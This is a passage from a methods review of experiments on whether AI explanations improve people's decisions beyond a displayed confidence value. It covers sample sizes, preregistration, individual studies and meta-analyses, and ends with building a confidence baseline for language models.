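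Researchers should set the smallest worthwhile gain in accuracy by weighing the time and resources explanations take against the consequences of errors in the real task. Suppose an explanation takes four seconds to read and a wrong decision takes ten minutes to correct. Over 1,000 cases, people spend 67 minutes reading explanations, so the explanations must prevent about seven errors to make up that time. That is a gain of 0.7 percentage points, before counting the resources needed to produce the explanations. Where errors are dangerous, a smaller gain could be worthwhile.

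### How many people and how many cases

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting the smallest gain that matters, if it exists. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\times(\text{standard deviation})^2}{(\text{smallest gain})^2}$$

The standard deviation here is how much people's accuracy scores vary. It was about 5.5 points in the beer-review experiment and 11.5 in the used-car experiment, where each person judged only 16 cars.

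| Smallest gain | People per group, scores vary by 5.5 points | People per group, scores vary by 11.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 30 | 130 |
| 2 points | 120 | 520 |
| 1 point | 480 | 2,100 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting the 0.7-point gain in the cost example would take about 1,000 people per group, even with the smaller variation. Giving each person more cases makes their scores vary less, until they get tired.

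More people can't make up for too few cases. If the effect of highlights varies between reviews by 10 points, an experiment with 50 reviews has an uncertainty of almost three points in each direction even with a million participants. Researchers can include both kinds of variation in a mixed-effects model, which treats the people and the cases as random samples from larger populations:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+(\beta_1+s_j)E_i+u_i+w_j$$

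Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that person *i* gets case *j* right, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. $E_i$ is 1 if the person sees explanations and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_0$ is the starting level without explanations and $\beta_1$ is the average effect of explanations. The model also allows for differences in people's skill ($u_i$), in how easy the cases are ($w_j$) and in how much explanations help on each case ($s_j$).

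Mishra and colleagues used a model of this kind, without $s_j$. They found that accuracy varied a great deal between cars but almost not at all between people. If people were right 67% of the time on a typical car, they would be right about 84% of the time on a car one standard deviation easier. A model without $s_j$ accounts for this difference in difficulty, but it can overstate how well an effect would carry over to other cars.

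One of their comparisons shows how much the number of cases matters. The AI also judged each car from its photos alone and from its specifications alone. When the AI's final verdict was wrong, people rejected it 46.5% of the time if these two judgments disagreed and 31.2% of the time if they agreed. This 15-point gap comes from 960 decisions about only 16 cars, eight in each group. When the researchers compared cars instead of decisions, the gap was no longer significant (*p* = .086).

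### Several comparisons and a plan made in advance

If an experimenter makes ten independent comparisons and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which Bansal and colleagues used, limits this risk by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With four explanation displays, each compared with the confidence baseline, *p* has to be below .0125 instead of .05.

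The correction makes false discoveries rarer but real gains harder to detect, so a non-significant result is even weaker evidence of no gain. The intervals have to widen too. For the beer reviews, correcting for four comparisons gives an interval of about −3 to +1. Researchers can limit these drawbacks by choosing one main comparison, such as the explanation condition minus the confidence baseline, and labelling the others exploratory.

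Researchers should publicly register their main measure before they collect data. Otherwise they could try several measures and report only the one that favours the explanation. The registration should also state the smallest gain that matters, the number of participants and cases, the rules for excluding participants and the statistical model. It should define which results would count as a gain, as a gain too small to matter or as inconclusive.

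Mishra and colleagues registered their hypotheses, design and analysis, so readers can check how many predictions they made. They predicted that explanations would help, which let them use a one-sided test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. The result was significant (*p* = .025), but this was one of four hypotheses, and the result would miss the Bonferroni threshold of .0125.

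### Time and self-reported trust

If two displays lead to equally accurate decisions, the faster one is better. Explanations take time to read, but they can save time by directing people to the relevant part of a case. Of the people in the beer-review experiment who mentioned using explanations, 27% said the highlights helped them read faster. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether this was true. In the used-car experiment, people had to view each car for at least 20 seconds, which could have hidden any time saved.

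Researchers should record the time for each case and report the median, because a few long breaks can distort an average. But time alone can't show whether a display is good, since people also get faster when they stop checking the AI. If people are three seconds faster per case with explanations but accept more incorrect predictions, they may be faster because they are checking less.

Questionnaires about trust can help explain behaviour, but researchers still need to record the behaviour itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its advice. Self-reports therefore accounted for only 18% of the variation in following advice (0.43² ≈ 0.18). The correlation with using the explanations was weaker, at 0.26.

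Even a perfect correlation would show only that people who trust the AI follow it more often, whether or not it is right. People may trust an AI because it agrees with them, or follow one they distrust because they have no better option. They can also find a display useful when it doesn't improve their decisions. In the beer-review experiment, 70% of people who saw hand-picked highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its prediction and confidence, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

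## What explanations have added to displayed confidence

In most experiments where people could already see a model's confidence, adding an explanation did not make them more accurate. In the clearest exception, the explanation gave people information they lacked and could use to check the AI's answer.

### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for their beer-review, book-review and law-school tasks, and matched the AI's accuracy to theirs. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw an explanation in one of these forms:

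- support for the AI's answer, as highlighted words in a review or a written argument about a law-school question
- support for the AI's answer and for its second choice
- an adaptive explanation, which covered the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low

On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's confidence outscored both unaided people and the AI, and no explanation significantly improved on confidence alone. On beer reviews, people scored 0.89 with confidence alone and 0.88 when they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer, compared with 0.82 for unaided people and 0.84 for the AI. Highlights picked by a researcher did no better than those picked by a program.

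The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations supporting the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight.

The exception was book reviews, where highlights supporting the AI's answer improved people's performance by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law-school questions. But the group that saw only confidence saw the same mistakes and feedback, so this doesn't explain why the highlights helped.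 The set contained only eight AI errors, so the improvement may be due to chance, and it would add less than one point to overall accuracy.

The adaptive explanations made people more cautious. When the AI's confidence was low, people who saw support for both answers agreed with the AI less often than people who saw support only for its answer. But their accuracy didn't improve significantly, probably because doubting a prediction helps only if the person can then find the right answer.

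Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Of the comments from people who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 17 people (5%) described checking the AI's reasoning. The share of people who mentioned using the AI's confidence was about the same with or without explanations.

The law-school results are less secure than the others. Participants saw the AI's confidence rescaled so that its top two answers added up to 100%. If the AI gave the four answers 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, they would see 67% for the top answer. The researchers describe calibrating confidence only for the reviews, so the law-school baseline was probably weaker, though explanations still did not improve on it. The participant numbers are also unclear, because 35% of the 508 recruits is 178 people, too few to fill five groups of 100.

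On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence scored seven points higher than people without the AI. No participants saw the prediction without the confidence, so the experiment can't show how much of that gain came from the confidence.

### Accuracy and understanding in the income task

Papantonis and Belle included a group that saw only predictions. They conclude that showing the model's uncertainty was enough to improve accuracy, but their comparisons provide little support for this.

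They compared each group's final accuracy with the model's fixed accuracy of 75%. The group that saw only predictions did not score significantly above 75%, while the other three groups did. However, a group can score above 75% because its members were already good at the task. The two groups that received the most information already averaged more than 75% before seeing the model's output, and they did not improve significantly on their first answers.

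The prediction-only group did improve significantly, and by more than any other group. To show that displaying confidence helped, the researchers would need evidence that people who saw it improved more than people who saw only predictions, but in the published averages, those who saw confidence improved less.

Their figures on switching show the same pattern. The last column below gives the number of wrong answers people corrected minus the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones, per 100 cases in which they initially disagreed with the model.

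| What people saw | Switched to the model's answer | Right after switching | Net gain per 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Prediction and confidence | 37% | 67% | 13 |
| Also accuracy figures for each class | 45% | 58% | 7 |
| Also feature-weight charts | 34% | 59% | 6 |

These differences don't show that confidence made people choose better, but they don't prove that the extra information did harm either. People who start with more right answers have less to gain from switching, and each group probably switched only about 50 times in all.

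Papantonis and Belle also found that people improved when they were unsure and the model was confident. They present this as an important part of how confidence helps. But one of the three groups that improved significantly was the prediction-only group, which couldn't see the model's confidence. That group could have improved because the model's confident predictions were usually right.

When both the person and the model were confident, accuracy fell significantly only in the group with charts. The researchers suggest that the charts led people to rely on the model too much or overloaded them with information. The drop could also be due to chance, since this is one of 16 combinations of group and confidence level.

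The evidence that charts improved understanding is much stronger. People who saw only predictions did worse on the final test than those who saw charts, even though they rated their own understanding about as highly.

Papantonis and Belle give 120 participants in their abstract but 112 in the description of their methods, and they don't explain the difference. Either way, each group had only about 30 people.

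### Highlights for people with legal training

In the study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, the people who checked contract claims had degrees in law or administration and worked in legal roles. Some of them first answered with the model's prediction and confidence available, then saw either highlights or similar contracts from the model's training data. The table includes only groups that received feedback.

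| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Highlights added | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Training examples added | 86.3% | 15.4% |

As with the beer reviews, people with explanations did better when the AI was correct and worse when it was wrong. But the AI made few errors. The percentages in the last column fit counts of 7 out of 26, 4 out of 27 and 4 out of 26, so the apparent harm is a difference of about three decisions. Since this model's confidence values were uninformative, explanations could have helped a lot, but neither kind clearly did.

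### Evidence for factual answers

Explanations did improve on displayed confidence in an experiment on factual questions. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) studied a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The questions, such as how many seasons a television series ran, came from real Google searches. Participants accepted or rejected each answer, gaining 15 cents for accepting a correct one and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

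The researchers put 75 people in each of seven groups and chose questions so that exactly half of the system's answers were correct. Someone who accepted every answer or rejected every answer would therefore be right 50% of the time. Each person judged the system's answers to 40 questions from a pool of 120.

| What people heard or saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Answer only, spoken | 57.2% |
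| Answer and calibrated confidence, spoken | 68.1% |
| Also a Wikipedia sentence, spoken | 75.6% |
| Also a researcher's summary of the evidence, spoken | 71.3% |
| Also a Wikipedia paragraph, spoken | 70.4% |
| Also a Wikipedia sentence, on screen | 74.7% |
| Also a Wikipedia paragraph, on screen | 77.6% |

Displaying confidence added 10.9 percentage points over bare answers, and the spoken sentence added another 7.5. If the researchers had compared the sentence only with bare answers, they would have measured a gain of 18.4 points, more than half of which came from confidence.

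The spoken sentence also helped people catch errors. They accepted 34% of wrong answers with it and 40% with confidence alone. Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 85% of correct answers with the sentence and 76% without it. In signal detection terms, they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones (*d′* rose from about 1.0 to 1.5) and only slightly more willing to accept answers in general (*c* moved from about −0.2 to −0.3).

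The spoken summary and the spoken paragraph did not significantly improve on confidence. Most people who heard the paragraph thought it was too long. A listener can't skim or glance back, which probably explains why the same paragraph worked much better on screen.

The spoken comparison is the fairest because no group saw confidence alone on a screen. The 77.6% for the written paragraph may be partly due to reading instead of listening, and not only to the evidence. People took about 24 seconds per question with the spoken sentence and 9 seconds with confidence alone, so avoiding each mistake took roughly three extra minutes. When the sentence was on screen, they took about 10 seconds per question.

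The selection of questions favoured explanations, because González and colleagues discarded cases in which the system found the right answer but presented irrelevant evidence. In ordinary use, such evidence could lead people to reject correct answers. The researchers also told participants not to search for the answers themselves, which users of a real assistant could often do. The gain might be smaller without these restrictions.

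### What the Wikipedia sentence gave people

González and colleagues suggest that their explanations worked because they told people something new. A sentence stating that a series was cancelled after two seasons gives useful information to someone who doesn't know how long it ran, whereas highlights in a beer review mark words the person can already read.

Even an ideal decision-maker could gain from the Wikipedia passage, because the system's evidence included it and people could not otherwise see it.

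The evidence still misled people on some questions. The researchers attribute 60% to 65% of the mistakes people made when shown explanations to passages that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, the system answered with 37% confidence that Saint Anthony of Padua is the patron saint of adoptive parents. Its evidence was a sentence about his birth and religious order that didn't mention adoption.

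Another 30% to 35% of mistakes involved passages that shared words with the question. Asked how many baseball teams play in the National League, the system answered 30. According to its evidence, 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. People could have caught the error by reading to the end, but many apparently stopped when they saw the number and the league's name together.

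### When checking is cheaper than solving

People may ignore even conclusive evidence if checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the explanation condition, the screen also highlighted a path to that exit. If the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

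Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to someone. Solving an easy maze takes 1 point of effort, solving a hard one takes 4, and tracing a highlighted path takes 1 in either maze. Assume that anyone who solves a maze gets the right answer.

| Strategy | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Solve the maze | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Trace the path and solve only if it crosses a wall | 10 − 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 8.8 | 10 − 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 8.2 |

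The person should solve the easy maze herself, with or without the path. On the hard maze, her best choice is to check the answers if she has a path and to accept them all, including the wrong ones, if she doesn't. If the explanation were instead a list of directions, and following them took away 2 points, checking would be worth 7.2 and accepting everything would again be better.

The first experiment, with 340 people, largely followed this pattern. Highlighted paths made no detectable difference to overreliance on small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, but they reduced overreliance and improved accuracy on large mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had also expected less overreliance on mazes of 25 by 25 but did not find it. Each person given large mazes saw only three wrong suggestions in the scored part.

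In later experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow, and also fell when people earned more for correct answers. People seem to decide whether checking is worth the effort, which suggests that overreliance isn't inevitable.

The comparison group in the first experiment saw only the AI's suggestion, without its confidence or any information about its accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can beat a bare prediction, but not that it can beat displayed confidence. An explanation probably would have beaten displayed confidence on these mazes, because tracing a path settles whether the exit is right, while even 95% confidence leaves some doubt.

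### The case for verification

Fok and Weld (2023) generalise from results like these in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. Both had worked on the experiment with reviews and law-school questions.

They compare a highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm with highlighted praise for the special effects in a film review. The sentence is enough to confirm his birthplace if it comes from a trusted source. The praise doesn't establish whether the review is positive, because the writer may go on to call the film terrible. Both explanations highlight text, so the format doesn't determine whether an explanation is useful.

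For a single decision, it also matters little whether the explanation describes how the model really reached its answer. An accurate list of thousands of model weights would be useless to most people, while a proof that the model produced afterwards could settle whether the answer is correct. Fok relates this to research on human groups, where a member with the right answer can persuade the others more easily if they know enough to recognise a correct solution.

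Verification can make even a weak AI useful. In one of the paper's examples, a person identifies 80% of pictures correctly by herself and the AI identifies only 10%. If she can check each of its answers perfectly, she can accept the correct ones and otherwise use her own judgement. She will then be right on 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 82% of pictures.

Many explanations allow only partial checking. If an AI explains its answer to a maze with a path that crosses a wall, people can tell that the path is wrong, but not that the maze has no way out. If three exits are all reachable and the question is which is closest, the path to one exit doesn't help much. Fok predicts that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, because people could then compare them.

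A flaw in an explanation can also be a useful warning, as when a lung-cancer model highlights something outside the lung. The paper gives two reasons why looking for such flaws seldom improves decisions. A model can make a wrong prediction for a plausible reason, so people see no flaw. It can also make a right prediction for a bad reason, and people who notice the flaw may then reject a correct answer. Even if they don't, they have to solve the case themselves and save no time.

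Fok supports the argument with a table of 29 published results. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification and the team did not outperform both partners. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both. In the remaining three, teams outperformed both partners with or without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because deciding whether an explanation "enables verification" takes judgement, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided. At least two of the five successes are also doubtful. González and colleagues asked people only to accept or reject answers and had no group working alone, so their experiment couldn't show that a team answered more questions correctly than either partner alone. Another success comes from a quiz experiment that Bansal and colleagues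 list as a failure because the AI outperformed top trivia players.

The verification account also doesn't predict that every checkable explanation will beat displayed confidence. Testing for complementary performance means comparing a team with its members, while testing against the confidence baseline means comparing two displays. Of the five successes, the experiment by González and colleagues is important here because it compared the two displays directly.

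### Explanations shown after the prediction

In the 2026 experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people chose the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. The explanation was either a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the model or a paragraph written by a language model.

People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, accuracy stayed at 33.7% after the explanation. On puzzles where the AI was right, it fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of about three answers.

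People saw only a general accuracy figure of about 76%, not the AI's confidence in each puzzle. That figure summarised results for two models that had scored 87.9% and 62.5% in testing, so it described neither well. The last step therefore shows what an explanation added to a prediction and a general accuracy figure, not what it would add to displayed confidence in each puzzle. People had also answered twice before they saw the explanation, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

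The two other experiments by Cohen and colleagues did display probabilities. On visual puzzles, the groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group shown probabilities scored highest, but the differences were not significant.

On law-school questions, by contrast, people who saw a language model's explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 47.0% for people who saw its probabilities. A third group, who saw the arguments written by Bansal and colleagues' researcher, scored 55.5%. The AI alone scored 60%.

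A gap of 25.5 points is hard to dismiss, even with only 20 people in each group. But the probabilities made a poor baseline. The researchers obtained them by asking the language model how confident it was in each answer, and did not calibrate them. The model often gave very high values to wrong answers. No group saw both probabilities and explanations, so the experiment also can't show what explanations would add to a display of confidence. (The article gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from AI errors, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

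The content of the explanations may have mattered too. The researchers asked the model for a sentence or two on each of the four answers and showed its text unedited. If participants saw all four comments, they could compare the arguments instead of reading a case for one answer.

### Informing and persuading

An explanation can persuade people by making every prediction seem more convincing. To inform them, it has to be more convincing for right predictions than for wrong ones. Reporting people's accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers helps distinguish these effects. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people who saw confidence or probabilities, and the second is for those who saw an explanation.

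| Task and explanation | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, spoken Wikipedia sentence | 76% → 85% | 60% → 66% |
| Law-school questions, language model's explanation | 55% → 89% | 35% → 48% |
| Contract claims, highlights | 84% → 87% | 27% → 15% |
| Visual puzzles, language model's explanation | 76% → 84% | 38% → 16% |

For factual questions, "right" means accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one. In the law-school and puzzle experiments, participants saw the explanation instead of the probabilities. The two puzzle groups also received predictions from different models on different puzzles, so the explanation may not have caused the difference between them.

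In all four rows, people with explanations did better when the AI was right, which either persuasion or information would produce. They did better when it was wrong only in the first two rows. The figures for contracts and puzzles look more like persuasion, though both come from small samples.

An example shows how much an explanation could add to a confidence value. Suppose a model's displayed confidence is 70% for a group of cases and it is right on 70% of them, so the odds that a prediction is correct are 7 to 3. Suppose also that a person finds 90% of the explanations for its correct predictions convincing.

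| Explanations for wrong predictions that seem convincing | Chance the prediction is right if the explanation is convincing | Chance if it is unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 54% |
| 20% | 91% | 23% |

In the first row, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, from 7:3 to about 7.9:3, so it should barely change the person's mind. If it makes her feel 90% sure, it has persuaded her without giving her much information. In the second row, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds by 4.5, which gives her good reason to accept the prediction, and an unconvincing one gives her good reason to reject it.

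Researchers can estimate these rates in a pilot by asking people to rate explanations for correct and incorrect predictions. They should compare predictions with similar confidence, because otherwise an explanation that looks weak whenever confidence is low might seem informative even though it only repeats the confidence value.

Explanations are most likely to improve on displayed confidence when they contain evidence that would be hard to produce for a wrong answer. No unbroken path leads to a wrong exit in a maze, and a reliable source seldom states a wrong birthplace. But a mostly negative review often contains a few kind words that a program could highlight to support calling it positive.

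*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* describes a display that marks matching patches, such as the heads of two birds, in the picture being classified and in known examples of the predicted class. People can compare the patches themselves, and they rejected wrong labels more accurately with this display than with the others in the study. The group without explanations used a different classifier, so the patches may not account for all of the gain over confidence.

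Explanations can't settle some predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened. An explanation might still reveal a data error or a fact that the model lacks. Otherwise, the most useful information about the prediction is how often similar predictions turn out to be right, which calibrated confidence already provides.

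## What pooled analyses of many studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. Because experiments use different tasks and scores, meta-analysts usually convert each result to a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. A standardized difference of 0.1 would be about half a percentage point of accuracy in the beer-review experiment, where scores had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and slightly more than one point in the used-car experiment, where the standard deviation was 11.5 points.

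### Explanations compared with AI help without them

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had an AI's help with explanations outperformed people working alone by 0.52, but much of that gain could come from the AI's predictions. Haag therefore compared people who saw explanations with people who had the AI's help without them. Across 68 comparisons and 7,706 participants, explanations raised performance by an average of 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16).

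With the standard deviations above, 0.09 equals a gain of half a point to one point, and the top of the interval is below two points. Although the average gain is small, some explanations could help a lot and others could do harm.

Haag also graded each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its methods distorted the result. Common flaws included excluding participants after they had been assigned to groups and not describing how they were assigned.

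| Risk of bias | Average effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (95% interval −0.01 to 0.15). Poor methods may have inflated the benefit. However, only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, and they may have differed in other ways, such as testing better explanations. When Haag compared explanations against no AI help, studies at low risk had a larger average effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37).

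The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for explanations of what would change the prediction. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation's format matters less than whether people can use it to check the answer.

### How many comparison groups saw confidence

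Haag treated all AI help without explanations as one baseline and did not separate groups that saw only predictions from groups that also saw the model's confidence.

The 33 studies come from 27 reports, 23 of which included a group with AI help but no explanations. Haag mentions showing that group the model's confidence in only two of the 23: the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, and a study in which visitors to an art festival judged whether mushrooms were edible. Haag's description of a third study, on identifying wild bees, is unclear on this point. Zhang and colleagues' census experiment had a group that saw confidence, but Haag left that group out and used the one that saw only predictions.

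The true number may be higher, because a short description can omit some of what the screen showed. For example, Haag's description of an experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen on pictures of objects and dogs does not mention confidence, but another meta-analysis cites the experiment as one that showed people the model's uncertainty.

The average of 0.09 therefore mostly describes what explanations add to bare predictions. Suppose they add 0.10 to bare predictions and nothing to displayed confidence. If 21 reports used the first baseline and two used the second, with equal weight for each report, the average would be 0.09. It would also be 0.09 if explanations added 0.09 in both cases, so Haag's result is consistent with either possibility.

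Explanations add little even to predictions shown alone, which gives some reason to doubt that they add much on average when people already see the model's confidence. But this isn't conclusive, because some people might benefit from an explanation only when they can also see the model's confidence.

The other meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), is earlier and smaller. Its average effect was similar, at 0.07, but with only 11 comparisons, the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30. The researchers estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

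Schemmer and colleagues counted displayed confidence as a kind of explanation, so their baseline was always a bare prediction. Their comparison of AI help with and without explanations therefore excluded the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which are among the best tests of whether explanations improve on confidence but had no bare-prediction group. Two of the 11 comparisons tested confidence against bare predictions. Leaving out those two raises the average slightly, to about 0.09.

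### Teams compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments to test for complementary performance. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (effect size −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended strongly on which partner was better. Teams did better than either partner alone when people outperformed the AI (average effect 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54).

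Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which an AI was 73% accurate on several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds in pictures, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it.

The researchers also checked whether teams did better when people saw explanations or the AI's confidence.

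| What people saw | Effects | Team compared with the better partner |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 142 | −0.25 |
| No explanations | 228 | −0.21 |
| Confidence | 101 | −0.12 |
| No confidence | 269 | −0.29 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the paper suggests that researchers may want to give explanations and confidence less emphasis, but the evidence on confidence is too weak to support that advice. Teams did better by 0.17 standard deviations in experiments that displayed confidence than in those that didn't, nearly twice Haag's estimate for explanations. Assuming the two averages are independent, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.1 to +0.45. If the standard deviation were ten points, that range would run from a loss of one point to a gain of 4.5.

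### Why comparing different studies can mislead

The experiments that displayed confidence also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AIs. Any of these differences could hide a benefit of displaying confidence or make one appear where none exists. A larger sample would make the comparison more precise, but it would not solve this problem.

Suppose showing confidence always improves a team's result by 0.20, but researchers show it more often in experiments where the AI is better than people.

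| | People outperform the AI | AI outperforms people | Share of experiments where people are better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence not displayed | +0.40 | −0.60 | 40% | −0.20 |
| Confidence displayed | +0.60 | −0.40 | 20% | −0.20 |

Displaying confidence helps whether the AI or the human is the better partner, but the averages with and without it are identical because experiments that display confidence are more likely to have an AI that is hard to beat. A different mix of experiments could make a useless display look helpful. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor in a separate analysis, so their result for confidence doesn't adjust for which partner was better.

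Comparing randomly assigned groups within a study avoids this problem because the groups have the same task and AI. A meta-analyst can calculate the difference within each study and then average the differences.

Schemmer and colleagues' data include two comparisons of showing confidence with showing predictions alone. One is Zhang and colleagues' census task, which had only nine people in each group. In the other, by Fügener and colleagues, 152 people who saw an AI's certainty identified 80.1% of dog breeds correctly, and 160 people who saw only its predictions identified 79.9%. The 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to +2.5 percentage points. This second comparison is better evidence about the effect of confidence on one task than the 370 pooled effects, but it can't show what happens on other tasks.

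The finding that teams do better when people outperform the AI also comes from comparing different experiments. The gap is far larger, at 1.00, so a few differences in task or participants are less likely to explain all of it. But the finding doesn't prove that replacing an AI with a less accurate one would improve a team.

### Explanations with feedback

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that most experiments give people too little chance to learn when to rely on an AI. It re-analysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues used. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included feedback during the main task.

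The table shows how teams compared with the better partner, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| No explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

In experiments with feedback, teams did better by about 0.60 when people saw explanations (interval 0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help teams only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since people who see the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong predictions.

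However, none of the studies randomly varied feedback, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one for confidence. The figure for explanations with feedback also rests on only 24 effects. (The paper counts 172 effects with explanations in total, while Vaccaro and colleagues counted 142 in the same data.)

The experiments by Bansal and colleagues show how the comparison can mislead. Participants received feedback, and the teams outperformed both people and the AI working alone, so the experiments seem to support the idea that explanations work well with feedback. But the teams' success is not evidence that the explanations helped, because the researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to people's, and people who received the same feedback but saw only the AI's confidence did about as well.

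Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of Vaccaro and colleagues' factors added in turn, and the direction of the results did not change. This makes it less likely that one of these factors alone explains the results, but it can't rule out unrecorded factors or several factors acting together. For example, one factor was which partner performed better, but that doesn't show how closely the two were matched.

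The researchers also examined three studies that had published results for each case and found that, over time, people learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had useful information about it, but not otherwise. This is more direct evidence of learning, although it doesn't show that explanations caused it. A later version of the paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, calls for experiments that vary people's opportunities to learn.

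Such an experiment would need four groups, all shown the AI's prediction and confidence. The groups would differ in whether they also saw explanations and whether they received feedback. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should improve on the confidence baseline more with feedback than without it.

### What a decisive pooled analysis would compare

To find out what explanations add to displayed confidence, a meta-analysis should include only studies that randomly assigned people to the confidence baseline or the explanation condition and kept everything else the same.

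Schemmer and colleagues' figures for the experiments by Bansal and colleagues show this on a small scale. The third column averages the three or four explanation groups in each task.

| Task | Confidence only | Confidence and explanations | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 90.5% | 91.5% | +0.14 |
| Beer reviews | 89.0% | 88.3% | −0.11 |
| Law-school questions | 69.5% | 68.8% | −0.05 |

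The average standardized difference is about zero. With roughly 100 people in each group, its 95% interval is about −0.13 to +0.12, not accounting for variation between cases. These three tasks show no sign of an average benefit, but they all come from one research team and involve similar kinds of explanation. Including González and colleagues' spoken Wikipedia sentence, which improved on displayed confidence, would raise the average.

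A reliable average would require many more studies. If effects vary between studies as much as Schemmer and colleagues estimated, and each study has 100 people per group, estimating the average effect to within 0.1 would take about 36 studies. Estimating it to within 0.2 would take nine.

The analysis should also report how much the effect varies between studies. For each study, it should record how well the confidence values separated correct predictions from incorrect ones, how accurate people and the AI each were alone, whether people received feedback, and whether they could use the explanation to check the answer. It should report results separately for the AI's correct and incorrect predictions. If the studies also include a group that saw only the AI's predictions, the analysis can estimate the effect of displaying confidence.

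## Using the baseline with language models

A classifier picks a category, while a language model writes its answer and often gives its reasons in the same paragraph. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine, the model may write several sentences about atomic numbers before answering "nitrogen". The confidence baseline is the word "nitrogen" with a confidence value beside it. To build it, experimenters have to separate the answer from the reasons and obtain a confidence value for the answer.

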